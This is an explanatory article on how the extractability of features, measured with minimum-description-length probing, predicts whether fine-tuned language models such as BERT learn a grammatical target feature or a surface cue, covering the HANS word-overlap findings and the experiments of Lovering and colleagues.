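# How the extractability of features predicts what fine-tuned language models learn

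## What does it mean for training data to fit two rules?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from their context. Developers usually train one in two stages. During *pretraining*, the network predicts missing or upcoming words in a very large body of unlabelled text and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce its errors. During *fine-tuning*, developers train the same network further on a much smaller set of labelled examples of a single task, such as sentences labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

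Labelled training examples often fit more than one rule. If every acceptable sentence in the set opens with the same word, and no unacceptable sentence does, a network can reach a perfect score by learning the grammar or by learning to spot the word. To tell which rule it learned, researchers have to test it on acceptable sentences that open with a different word, or unacceptable ones that open with that word. Since about 2019, they have studied which rule a fine-tuned model adopts and whether measurements of the model before fine-tuning can predict this.

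Much of this work uses BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 after pretraining it on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. BERT converts each word of a text into a long list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Together these lists are the model's *representation* of the text. A *feature* is a property that a text has or lacks, such as containing the word "the" or having its main verb in the past tense. To find out whether a representation carries information about a feature, researchers train a *probe*, a separate and usually small classifier, to predict the feature from the representation alone.

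Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, as Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020). A learner's preferences among those rules are its *inductive bias*. Some of this bias comes from the network's design. For example, recurrent networks, an older type that processes a sentence word by word, tend to pick up relations between nearby words. Pretraining adds more, because the weights already favour some rules over others when fine-tuning begins.

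### Two rules for one set of sentences

One example is the task of separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the only possible error is a verb that does not agree with its subject. "The girls are playing" is acceptable and "The girls is playing" is not. Agreement is the *target feature*, the property that determines the label. Checking it can require some knowledge of syntax, since other nouns may stand between the subject and the verb. In "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", the verb has to agree with "teachers", although "lawyer" is closer.

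Suppose every acceptable sentence in the training set starts with "often" and no unacceptable one does. The opening word is then a *surface cue*, a property of the wording that predicts the label in training but may not elsewhere. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) built tasks this way and sorted sentences into four kinds, according to whether each of the two features is present.

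| Kind of example | Sentence | Verb agrees? | Opens with "often"? | Correct label | Label under the opening-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Often the girls are playing. | yes | yes | acceptable | acceptable |
| Neither | The girls is playing. | no | no | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Cue-only | Often the girls is playing. | no | yes | unacceptable | acceptable |
| Target-only | The girls are playing. | yes | no | acceptable | unacceptable |

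Write t(x) = 1 if the verb in sentence x agrees with its subject and 0 if it does not, and s(x) = 1 if x opens with "often" and 0 if it does not. The correct label is y = t(x). In a training set that holds only "both" and "neither" sentences, t(x) = s(x) for every x. Whatever penalty ℓ the training procedure attaches to a wrong prediction, the totals for the two rules are therefore equal term by term:

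Σ ℓ(t(x), y) = Σ ℓ(s(x), y)

Fine-tuning changes the weights to lower this total, which is the same under either rule. Adding more sentences of the same two kinds does not make the totals differ. Data with this property are called *ambiguous training data*.

Ambiguous data in fact fit four rules that depend on these two features alone. Each such rule must assign a label to all four kinds of sentence, and ambiguous data fix only two of those labels. The four rules are that agreement alone determines the label, that the opening word alone does, that a sentence needs both features to be acceptable, and that either feature is enough. Cue-only sentences, correctly labeled "unacceptable", eliminate the opening-word rule and the either-feature rule. Only target-only sentences can then separate the remaining two.

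Cue-only and target-only sentences are *counterexamples*: they contain one feature without the other, and their label follows the target. Lovering and colleagues varied only the number of cue-only examples in training. They reasoned that real datasets commonly contain the cue by itself, and they found target-only sentences hard to generate for many grammatical features. Their natural-language test sets also left out target-only sentences, so a model that had learned to require both features would have scored as well on them as one that had learned agreement alone.

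A score on ambiguous data cannot show which rule a model learned, so experimenters fine-tune on ambiguous examples and then test on counterexamples, where the rules give different answers. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 200 arithmetic problems with two inputs and one answer. The first input was always the answer minus 2 and the second always the answer plus 2, so "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both gave every training answer correctly. On test inputs such as 17 and 5, where the rules give 19 and 3, the fine-tuned model's answers matched the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. The arithmetic in the training problems favours neither rule, so the split must come from the model, the training procedure and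 details such as how the numbers were written (the first in Chinese numerals, the second in English words).

### The word-overlap finding

This line of research began with a case from natural language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for the 392,702 pairs in MNLI, the standard training set. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI learn the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

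That shortcut usually gives the right label in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs with full overlap where it gives the right label and 261 where it gives the wrong one, so about 90% of the overlapping pairs were labeled "entailment". For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". In one of the rare counterexamples, "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". The 261 counterexamples are weaker evidence against the shortcut than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

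MNLI is a less exact example than the "often" sentences. The overlapping pairs make up well under 1% of the data, and a tenth of them are cue-only examples. MNLI also contains entailed pairs without full overlap. The two rules therefore fit the data only about equally well, with the better rule fitting slightly more closely.

McCoy and colleagues tested which rule models had learned by writing templates for a test set called HANS, in which the shortcut is right for only half of the pairs. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS pairs with full overlap, it scored 95% where the correct answer was "entailment" and 16% where it was not, when guessing would give 50%. On the simplest cases, where the subject and object trade places ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"), it scored 0%. Lovering and colleagues give an example of the same form,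 in which the model concludes that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer". People also find HANS harder than MNLI, but they do about equally well on both kinds of pair. Crowdworkers scored 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others.

The 0% is the low end of a wide range. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, all from the same pretrained weights. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but on the examples with swapped subjects and objects they scored between 0% and 66%, with a mean of 19%. One would expect this spread if the data fit both rules and small random differences in training help determine which one a model learns, though the low mean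 shows that training mostly favored the shortcut.

HANS scores alone show only that a model's errors match the shortcut. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested more directly whether a model depends on a shortcut. It used a language model to rewrite inputs to remove a given surface pattern without changing the correct label, then measured how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with that pattern fell. For BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, nine of ten candidate patterns passed this test, and the pipeline recovered both the overlap and the negation shortcut.

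Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two open models from 2024, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a subset of MNLI. Both scored about 92% on MNLI, but they scored 39% and 45% on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail. Those scores are well above BERT's in 2019 but still below chance.

### What probes found in the same model

A model that had never learned who does what to whom could hardly avoid such errors, but probing experiments suggested that BERT had learned it. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) tested for semantic roles. In "Mary pushed John", for example, Mary is the one who pushes and John the one who gets pushed. With BERT's weights frozen, a small probe had to predict a phrase's role from only the vectors for that phrase and the verb it depends on, so any information about the rest of the sentence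 had to come through those vectors. The probe reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 91.3 with the smaller version of BERT and 92.3 with the larger, compared with only about 75 to 77 for a probe on word vectors that ignore context. Lovering and colleagues cite the result as accuracy above 90%.

The smaller version is the same pretrained model that failed on HANS. Its representation distinguishes a lawyer who follows from one who is followed, which is enough to reject the swapped sentence.

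The two findings can both be true. Researchers train a probe separately from the model, so a successful probe shows that a representation contains some information, but not that the model uses it to make predictions, as Belinkov explains in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). In experiments Belinkov describes, probes could learn to predict a property from the trained model even when that property had the same value in every training example and was therefore useless for the task. Tenney and colleagues also probed BERT before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning could in principle have erased the roles. McCoy and colleagues thought this unlikely because MNLI is tiny compared with BERT's pretraining data. They thought it most likely that BERT had the syntax and that MNLI gave too little indication of how syntax bears on inference.

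Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, named the two possible diagnoses. Under the "Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis", the pretrained representation lacks the syntax that the task needs. Under the "Missed Connection Hypothesis", the syntax is there but fine-tuning fails to connect it to the task. If the connection is missing, a few counterexamples that use one construction should also improve performance on others. If the syntax is missing, the model has to learn each construction from scratch, which takes more examples. When Min and colleagues added a small number of sentences with subject and object exchanged, BERT also improved on sentences with relative clauses and prepositional phrases, which the additions did not contain, but it still failed on passives. The missed connection therefore explains much of the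 failure, though the representation may lack the syntax for some constructions.

### Two proposed determinants

Both features were readable from BERT's representation, but BERT used the one that predicted the label less reliably. To explain this, Lovering and colleagues proposed that which feature a model uses depends on two quantities.

One factor is the *extractability* of each feature before fine-tuning, meaning how easily a classifier can learn the feature from the pretrained model. This depends on the effort required as well as the final accuracy, so one feature can be harder to extract than another even if a classifier can learn both with high accuracy. For example, detecting that the word "dog" occurs in a sentence is easier than detecting that "dog" is the subject of "run". Lovering and colleagues measure this difficulty in bits, and their hypothesis concerns how hard the target feature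 is to extract relative to the cue.

The other quantity is the *evidence* during fine-tuning, which they define as the share of training examples that are cue-only. When the share is zero, the data are ambiguous, and extractability alone should determine which rule the model learns. As the share rises, the cue predicts the label less well, and a model that relies on it is penalized more.

Under this hypothesis, the easier the target feature is to extract relative to the cue, the fewer cue-only examples a model should need before it adopts the target feature. For MNLI, this would mean that semantic roles, though present in BERT, were harder to extract than shared words, and that 261 counterexamples were too few to compensate.

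## How is the extractability of a feature measured?

A probe's final accuracy is the simplest measure of extractability, but it leaves out the effort needed to reach that accuracy. Lovering and colleagues studied 20 pairs of a surface cue and a target feature in the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. For 18 of the pairs, the models could reach high accuracy on each feature when trained on it alone, and they report that accuracy did not predict which of the two a model would rely on.

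A probe's accuracy can even be higher on the task that is harder to learn, as Voita and Titov found in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. They also trained probes to predict random tags. Each distinct word had the same random tag wherever it occurred, so a probe could only memorize the tags word by word. On vectors from ELMo's lowest layer, which doesn't use context, the probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones. This is probably because a word like "play" can be a noun or a verb, and the probe can't tell which from the word's vector alone, while the random tag is always the same. Memorizing thousands of arbitrary tags takes much more effort than learning a pattern, but accuracy doesn't reflect this.

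### Measuring effort in bits

Voita and Titov replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels. Suppose Alice has a set of sentences and their labels, and Bob has only the sentences. If both have the same classifier, and it gives the correct label probability p, Alice can send that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.01 bits, and one with probability 0.01 takes about 6.6 bits. This number of bits is the log loss that classifiers minimize in training, so a classifier that predicts the labels well also compresses them well.

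But Bob does not have Alice's trained classifier, and its weights could take more bits to send than the labels. *Prequential* coding, also called online coding, avoids sending the weights. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the classifier's design, its starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels without any classifier, at one bit each if there are two classes. Both then train the same classifier on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. After each block they train again on all the labels sent so far, until Bob has the full set.

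Let the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, with t_S = n, the size of the dataset. Let Lᵢ be the average loss on the next block, in bits per label, of the classifier trained on the first tᵢ examples. With K classes, the total is

MDL = t₁ log₂ K + Σ (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) Lᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

This total is the length of one particular code, which researchers use to estimate the minimum description length. It is low when the classifier predicts well after only a few examples. A classifier that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, and those losses stay in the total even if it becomes very accurate later.

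For example, 1,000 labels, half from each class, could be split into blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The invented losses below are for a cue that a model learns quickly and a target feature that it learns slowly.

| Labels sent | Labels the classifier has trained on | Surface cue: loss per label | Surface cue: bits | Target feature: loss per label | Target feature: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
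| 1–100 | none | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.3 | 180 |
| Total | | | 146 | | 515 |

Without any learning, each set of labels would take 1,000 bits to encode. The relative extractability is the cue's MDL divided by the target's, 146/515, or about 0.28. A value below 1 means the cue is easier to learn. With enough additional data, both classifiers might reach 99% accuracy, and comparing their final accuracies would then show no difference.

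Lovering and colleagues obtained more extreme values for BERT. With subject-verb agreement as the target feature and an opening word such as "often" as the cue, the cue took 12 bits and the target 150, a ratio of 0.08. When the cue was whether the verb agrees with the noun just before it, the cue took 305 bits and the target 113, a ratio of 2.7. This second cue is also a kind of agreement, which may be why it took more bits than the target.

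MDL also ranks the two tasks correctly in the ELMo experiment. Sending the real tags took 173,000 bits and sending the random tags took 302,000, although accuracy was higher for the random tags. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, MDL ranked the tasks correctly in all ten, while accuracy ranked them wrongly in eight.

Another way to estimate MDL is the *variational* code, which includes the classifier's weights directly in the code length, with a penalty that grows with the precision they need. For the same ELMo layer, it gave 163,000 bits for the real tags and 267,000 for the random ones, close to the prequential results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that earlier work on images had found variational codes much longer than prequential ones. The prequential code is also easier to compute, since it needs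 only an ordinary probe trained on growing portions of the data.

### How the amount of data changes the result

MDL depends on the size of the dataset as well as on the feature. In the example above, stopping after 200 labels would give 130 bits for the cue and 195 for the target, a ratio of 0.67. After 400 labels the ratio would be 0.42, and after 1,000 it is 0.28. The ratio changes even though the learning curves are the same, so ratios are comparable only between datasets of similar size.

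More data can reverse a ranking of representations. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an invented task. Each input is a string of d random bits, and the label indicates whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the raw bits. With few labels, the unreliable copy gives the shorter code because a classifier can use it immediately. With many more than d labels, a classifier can work out the hidden subset from the raw bits and predict every later label correctly, while the code based on the unreliable copy keeps getting longer.

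Whitney and colleagues therefore proposed *surplus description length*, which sums only the loss above a level that the researcher counts as solving the task. Once the classifier reaches that level, further data add nothing to the total. Such reversals are less likely for Lovering and colleagues' features because nearly all of them are fully learnable, so their losses can approach zero, but the size of the ratio still depends on the dataset.

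### A probe that is also a fine-tuning run

Voita and Titov froze the language model's weights and trained only a small classifier on its output. Lovering and colleagues instead measured a feature's extractability by fine-tuning the whole model to detect it. Their "probe" is a series of these fine-tuning runs, starting with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling the amount at each step.

Updating the model's weights during probing makes sense when the goal is to predict the outcome of fine-tuning. With a frozen probe, a feature could seem hard to extract even if a small change to the weights would make it easy. The drawback is that a low MDL shows only that the pretrained weights were a good starting point for learning the feature, not that the pretrained representation already contained it.

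The MDL also depends on how the researchers train the model. A higher learning rate or a different classifier could change it even if the pretrained weights stayed the same. In these experiments, T5 had a linear classifier on top, while BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 had a small neural network, so comparing a feature's MDL across these models is risky. The ratio is safer because it compares two features in the same model under the same training procedure, although that procedure may still suit one feature better.

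### Measuring the target feature without target-only examples

To measure how extractable the surface cue is, Lovering and colleagues trained each model to separate cue-only examples from "neither" examples. None of these examples contains the target feature, so the model can only tell them apart by the cue. The matching test for the target feature would use target-only and "neither" examples, but the researchers often could not write target-only sentences.

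Words like "ever" illustrate the problem. "No girl ever played" is acceptable and "A girl ever played" is not, because "ever" needs a context that a word such as "no" creates. Linguists have compiled a list of the expressions that create such contexts. Lovering and colleagues argue that a model could memorize this list, since arguably every correct sentence with a word like "ever" contains one of these expressions. Researchers therefore cannot separate the grammatical feature from its surface markers.

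They instead measured the target's extractability by training models to separate cue-only examples from "both" examples. In the agreement task, this means telling "Often the girls is playing" from "Often the girls are playing". Every sentence contains the cue, so the model has to use agreement to tell them apart.

One can object that measuring the target's MDL involves nearly the same task as the main experiment, whose outcome it is supposed to predict. In each task, the model has to label "both" sentences acceptable and cue-only sentences unacceptable, and all its weights can change. The main difference is that the main experiment also includes "neither" sentences. The target's MDL thus reflects how quickly a model learns from cue-only examples, and the outcome is how many cue-only examples it needs. Some correlation between the two would be unsurprising even if extractability explained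 nothing further.

The objection applies much less to the cue's MDL. Cue-only and "neither" sentences are both unacceptable, so the main task never requires a model to tell them apart. Yet the cue's MDL predicts RoBERTa's behavior better than the target's MDL does, when it should predict little by itself if the overlap between tasks explained everything. For T5, the target's MDL is the better predictor. The overlap also matters less when the training data are fully ambiguous, because fine-tuning then includes no cue-only examples.

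As a check, Lovering and colleagues measured the target both ways on artificial data, where they could generate all four kinds of example. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers, the cue was the presence of the number 2, and the classifier was a small recurrent network without pretraining. The table gives the results in thousands of bits.

| Target feature | Cue-only against "both" | Target-only against "neither" |
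|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 175.74 | 193.92 |
| Two neighboring numbers are equal | 242.19 | 248.68 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 607.46 |

Both methods rank the features in the same order. This partly answers the objection, since the right-hand column involves no cue-only examples. But there are only four features, and one is so easy that any sensible measure would put it first. For the hardest feature, the direct measurement is also about 50% higher than the indirect one, which would change the ratio considerably.

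The check is also less informative about real sentences, where the cue and the target can interact. In the number sequences, whether a 2 is present has almost no effect on whether two other numbers match. But in one of the sentence tasks, the cue is a negation word. The model has to accept "No student who was wrong ever resigned" and reject "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". Both contain a negation, so the model must work out which part of the sentence it applies to. If target-only sentences existed for this task, spotting some other word that permits "ever" might be enough to separate them from "neither" sentences. The indirect measurement could then make the feature look harder to extract than a direct one would.

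### Why some codes are longer than one bit per label

The artificial datasets each contained 200,000 examples, so Alice could send all the labels in 200,000 bits without training anything. Two of the four target features required more bits than that under either method. The highest figure was 607,000 bits, or about 3 bits per label.

Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the early blocks. A classifier trained on a few hundred examples can memorize them and then make very confident guesses about new ones. Suppose it is right only half the time but always gives its guess a probability of 63/64. Encoding a label then takes almost 0 bits when the guess is right and 6 bits when it is wrong, or about 3 bits on average. Giving both labels a probability of one half would take only 1 bit per label. For the hardest features, MDL therefore depends on both how slowly the network learns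 and how overconfident its mistakes are.

For very easy features, the choice of block size can determine most of the bit total. If the first block, 0.1% of the data, takes one bit per label, it accounts for 200 of the 290 bits for detecting a 1. That block adds the same number of bits for every feature, so it pulls the ratio between two easy features' totals toward 1.

As an alternative, Lovering and colleagues used the area under the validation loss curve, which plots the classifier's loss on held-out examples over the course of training. A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a small area because the loss is low from early on. The measure is closely related to MDL but does not add up the code lengths of successive blocks of data. The two measures showed similar overall trends but sometimes disagreed.

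Other researchers have kept the prequential code and corrected the overconfidence. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) recommends calibration, which adjusts a network's confidence to match how often it is right. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) calibrates the network during a single continuous training run and regularly retrains it on earlier examples. In the coin-flip example above, calibration would shorten the code from 3 bits per label to about 1.

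### Probing as a measure of inductive bias

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, arrive at a closely related measure from Bayesian statistics. They treat a frozen representation and a probe as one model. Before it sees any labels, this model assigns some probability to every possible way of labeling the dataset. The *evidence* is the probability it gave to the labels that turned out to be correct:

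p(y | x, R, P) = ∫ p(y | f) p(f | R(x), P) df

Here x is all the texts, y is all their labels, R is the representation, P is the probe's design together with the prior over its weights, and f is the set of outputs the probe could produce. A probe gives the correct labeling a low probability if it is too simple to fit that labeling, or so flexible that it could fit many others equally well. The evidence is therefore highest for the simplest probe that explains the data.

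The rules of probability connect this to the bits that Alice sends:

−log₂ p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x)

Each term on the right is the code length of the next label under a predictor that has learned from all the earlier ones. The negative logarithm of the evidence is thus a prequential code length with one label per block. A code of 146 bits corresponds to an evidence of 2⁻¹⁴⁶. However, a Bayesian predictor averages over all the weights that fit the data so far, which protects it from the overconfidence of a single network trained on a small block.

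Immer and colleagues also choose the best probe for each representation, whereas most studies use one design throughout. Across 28 tasks, random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. For predicting the tense of a word, fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, did better than a multilingual version of BERT. Probes with at least one hidden layer usually beat linear ones on tasks about single words and grammatical relations, so a linear probe's success is a poor measure of extractability. Even linear probes could overfit without enough regularization (a penalty on large weights).

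Immer and colleagues point out that their method, unlike that of Lovering and colleagues, makes no assumption about which features a model should use. It instead measures how well a representation suits a task as a whole. On ambiguous data, every function that fits the labels adds to the evidence, so high evidence, like a high score, does not show which rule the model will learn.

### What fine-tuning adds to a model

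A high MDL can mean that a feature takes many examples to learn or that there is nothing to learn. Random labels cost about one bit each forever. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, separate these cases by subtracting the loss that remains after training:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n L_test(θ*)

The sum is the prequential code length, where ℓ is the code length of label yᵢ under the weights θᵢ₋₁, which have learned from all the earlier examples. The code starts from the pretrained model's predictions, and the model updates as it goes, so it doesn't have to be retrained from scratch for every block. L_test(θ*) is the average code length of a new label under the final weights θ*. The difference, *excess description length*, is how much information the model has learned from the training labels and can apply to new examples.

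Suppose the final classifiers in the earlier example have losses of 0.01 bits per new label for the cue and 0.2 for the target feature. The same subtraction then reduces the cue's 146 bits to 136 and the target's 515 to 315. For 1,000 random labels, the code length and the total final loss are both about 1,000 bits, so the difference is about zero. A low value can therefore mean either that the model learned the feature very easily or that it learned nothing, and one needs the final loss to tell which.

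Donoway and colleagues use the measure to ask whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model already has or teaches it a new one. If the model already has the ability, a few examples should be enough to identify it. The information the model absorbs per example should then fall as the dataset grows, whereas it should rise at first if the ability is new. They report both patterns in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication first reduced the information it needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100. This suggests that earlier training can make a task much easier to learn, as the idea of extractability assumes.

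Prequential coding also applies when a model's weights do not change. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) uses it to compare fine-tuning with learning from examples in a prompt, treating the learning curve of each as a code length.

Excess description length has the same limitation on ambiguous data as the Bayesian evidence. Donoway and colleagues note that it measures how much a model's predictions improve, regardless of why they improve.

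## Does extractability predict which feature a model uses?

In a 2021 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Lovering and colleagues tested their hypothesis about extractability and evidence, first on artificial sequences of numbers and then on English sentences.

### Number sequences

In real sentences, a grammatical feature can rarely be separated completely from the words that go with it. Number sequences avoid this problem. Each input was ten whole numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the surface cue was the presence of the number 2. The classifier was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with no pretraining.

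Lovering and colleagues started with 200,000 training sequences, half with both the cue and the target feature and half with neither. They then replaced 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of these with cue-only sequences and trained a new network on each version. The test set had 1,000 sequences of each of these three kinds, plus 1,000 target-only ones. The table gives the MDLs in thousands of bits, with examples shortened to five numbers.

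| Target feature | Example with both features | MDL of the cue | MDL of the target | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 5 5 11 12 2 | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighboring numbers are equal | 11 12 3 3 2 | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 7 2 11 12 7 | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

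When the target was "contains a 1", the network made no errors on cue-only sequences once they made up 0.1% of the training data. But when the target was "the first and last numbers are equal", it still made errors on cue-only sequences when they made up a large share of the training data.

The share of cue-only examples, p, also determines how reliable the cue is. "Both" and "neither" examples make up the rest in equal parts, so the fraction of sequences with the cue that have a positive label is

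P(y = 1 | s = 1) = ((1 − p)/2) / ((1 − p)/2 + p) = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

The cue is right 99.8% of the time when p is 0.1%, 90% when it is 5%, 67% when it is 20% and 33% when it is 50%. In the easiest task, the network did not use a cue that was right 99.8% of the time. Lovering and colleagues call the evidence against the cue "only a handful of examples", but 0.1% of 200,000 examples is 200.

In other datasets, p can be a poor guide to the cue's reliability. In MNLI, word overlap predicts the correct label about 90% of the time, as a cue does here when p is 5%. But cue-only pairs make up less than 0.1% of MNLI, because most of its pairs do not contain the cue.

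The large vocabulary helps explain why the three equality features are so hard. The network only has to recognize one number to detect a 1, but it has to compare any two of 50,000 numbers to detect that the first and last are equal. If the numbers occur equally often, each one forms the matching pair in only about two of the 100,000 "both" sequences, so memorizing the pairs would take a very long time.

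The main weakness of this test is that it compares only two levels of relative extractability, with one ratio slightly above 1 and the other three close to 0. The results show that a very large difference matters, but not whether behavior changes gradually in between. The final version of the paper acknowledges that more features with wider variation would make the result more solid. The network also had no pretraining, so its MDLs reflect only how quickly this design learns each feature from scratch.

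### Grammatical features in English

For the second test, Lovering and colleagues wrote templates to generate English sentences and fine-tuned models to label each sentence acceptable or unacceptable. The target features came from three grammatical phenomena.

The first is subject-verb agreement, and some templates put several nouns between the subject and the verb. Another is the use of words like "ever", which linguists call *negative polarity items*.

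The templates also cover *filler-gap dependencies*. A verb like "recognize" normally needs an object, so "I know that you recognized" is incomplete. "I know what you recognized" is fine because "what" (the filler) stands for the missing object (the gap). A filler without a gap is also an error, as in "I knew what he recognized someone yesterday". Some templates add a harder error, where the gap is inside a clause the filler cannot connect to, as in "I know who he knew the lawyers that she believed".

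The surface cues were particular words, sentence length, singular nouns and verb tense. For agreement, another cue was whether the verb agrees with the nearest noun. The combinations gave 20 datasets: seven for agreement, four for negative polarity items and nine for filler-gap dependencies. One of the nine had no added surface cue. The table shows eight of the 20, with BERT's MDLs in bits.

| Target feature | Surface cue | MDL of the cue | MDL of the target | Relative extractability |
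|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ever" is in a suitable context | Nouns are singular | 15 | 292 | 0.05 |
| Filler and gap match | Sentence is longer | 28 | 443 | 0.06 |
| "Ever" is in a suitable context | Contains "no" or "not" | 46 | 225 | 0.20 |
| Filler and gap match | Tense of the verb | 159 | 278 | 0.57 |
| Verb agrees with its subject | Noun before the verb is singular | 77 | 93 | 0.83 |
| Filler and gap match | Contains particular words | 297 | 223 | 1.33 |
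| Verb agrees with its subject (harder sentences) | Verb agrees with the nearest noun | 319 | 173 | 1.84 |
| Filler and gap match | Nouns are singular | 3,421 | 299 | 11.44 |

For BERT, the target was easier to extract than the cue in seven of the 20 datasets. The same type of cue can be easy to extract in one dataset and very hard in another. Detecting singular nouns took BERT 15 bits in the sentences with "ever" and 3,421 bits in the filler-gap sentences. A feature's MDL therefore applies to a particular set of sentences and may not carry over to another.

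Lovering and colleagues started each training set with 2,000 examples, half "both" and half "neither", then added cue-only sentences at the same rates as before. At the 0.1% rate, they added about two sentences. They trained each model three times per setting, with a different random seed each time.

Four of the five models were pretrained language models from 2018 and 2019: BERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT that Facebook trained on more text), OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's T5. The fifth was an LSTM that used GloVe vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context. It learned only 11 of the 20 tasks, while the other four models eventually learned them all. Simpler classifiers, such as one that ignores word order, failed in pilot studies.

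### How much evidence each model needed

Lovering and colleagues summarized each model's results on a pair of features with the *required counterexample rate*, the lowest tested share of cue-only examples at which the model's F-score was above 0.99. If a model scores 0.7 at 0%, 0.9 at 1% and 0.995 at 5%, its required rate is 5%, though an untested share such as 2% might have been enough.

The F-score combines the fraction of accepted sentences that are acceptable with the fraction of acceptable sentences that the model accepts. The test set had 1,000 "both", 1,000 "neither" and 1,000 cue-only sentences. A model that follows only the cue accepts all the "both" and cue-only sentences, so half of the sentences it accepts are unacceptable and its F-score is 0.67. To score above 0.99, a model can make about 20 errors at most on the 3,000 sentences.

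If the hypothesis is right, the required rate should fall as relative extractability rises. Lovering and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pairs on two measures. A value of −1 means that ranking the pairs from highest to lowest relative extractability also ranks them from lowest to highest required rate, while 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The columns show how well the ratio, and each MDL alone, predicted the required rate. The last column gives the ratio's correlation from the final version of the paper.

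| Model | Ratio (cue/target) | MDL of the cue alone | MDL of the target alone | Ratio, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 | −0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 | −0.71 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 | −0.55 |
| LSTM with GloVe | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 | −0.48 (not significant) |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 | −0.29 (not significant) |

All five correlations with the ratio have the predicted sign. For the pairs with the highest ratios, the models needed no counterexamples. After training on fully ambiguous data, they labeled cue-only sentences correctly, even though following the cue would also have given them a perfect training score.

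Some of these cases are less impressive than they seem, because a model that can barely detect a cue must largely rely on something else. For BERT, the two highest ratios, about 10 and 11, come from filler-gap datasets in which detecting the cue took more than 3,000 bits. Lovering and colleagues report that two of the cues were very difficult for the models, almost certainly these two.

In the final version, Lovering and colleagues therefore excluded pairs when a model could not reach 90% accuracy on each feature alone. They still report that models with high ratios solved the task without any incentive in the training data.

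The final version also changed the main outcome from the required rate to the average F-score across the tested rates. On this measure, the correlation with relative extractability is 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2, 0.57 for T5 and 0.14 for the LSTM. The values are positive because a higher F-score is better. The LSTM's correlation is low partly because it needed a rate of 50% for most of the pairs it could learn, which leaves little variation to explain.

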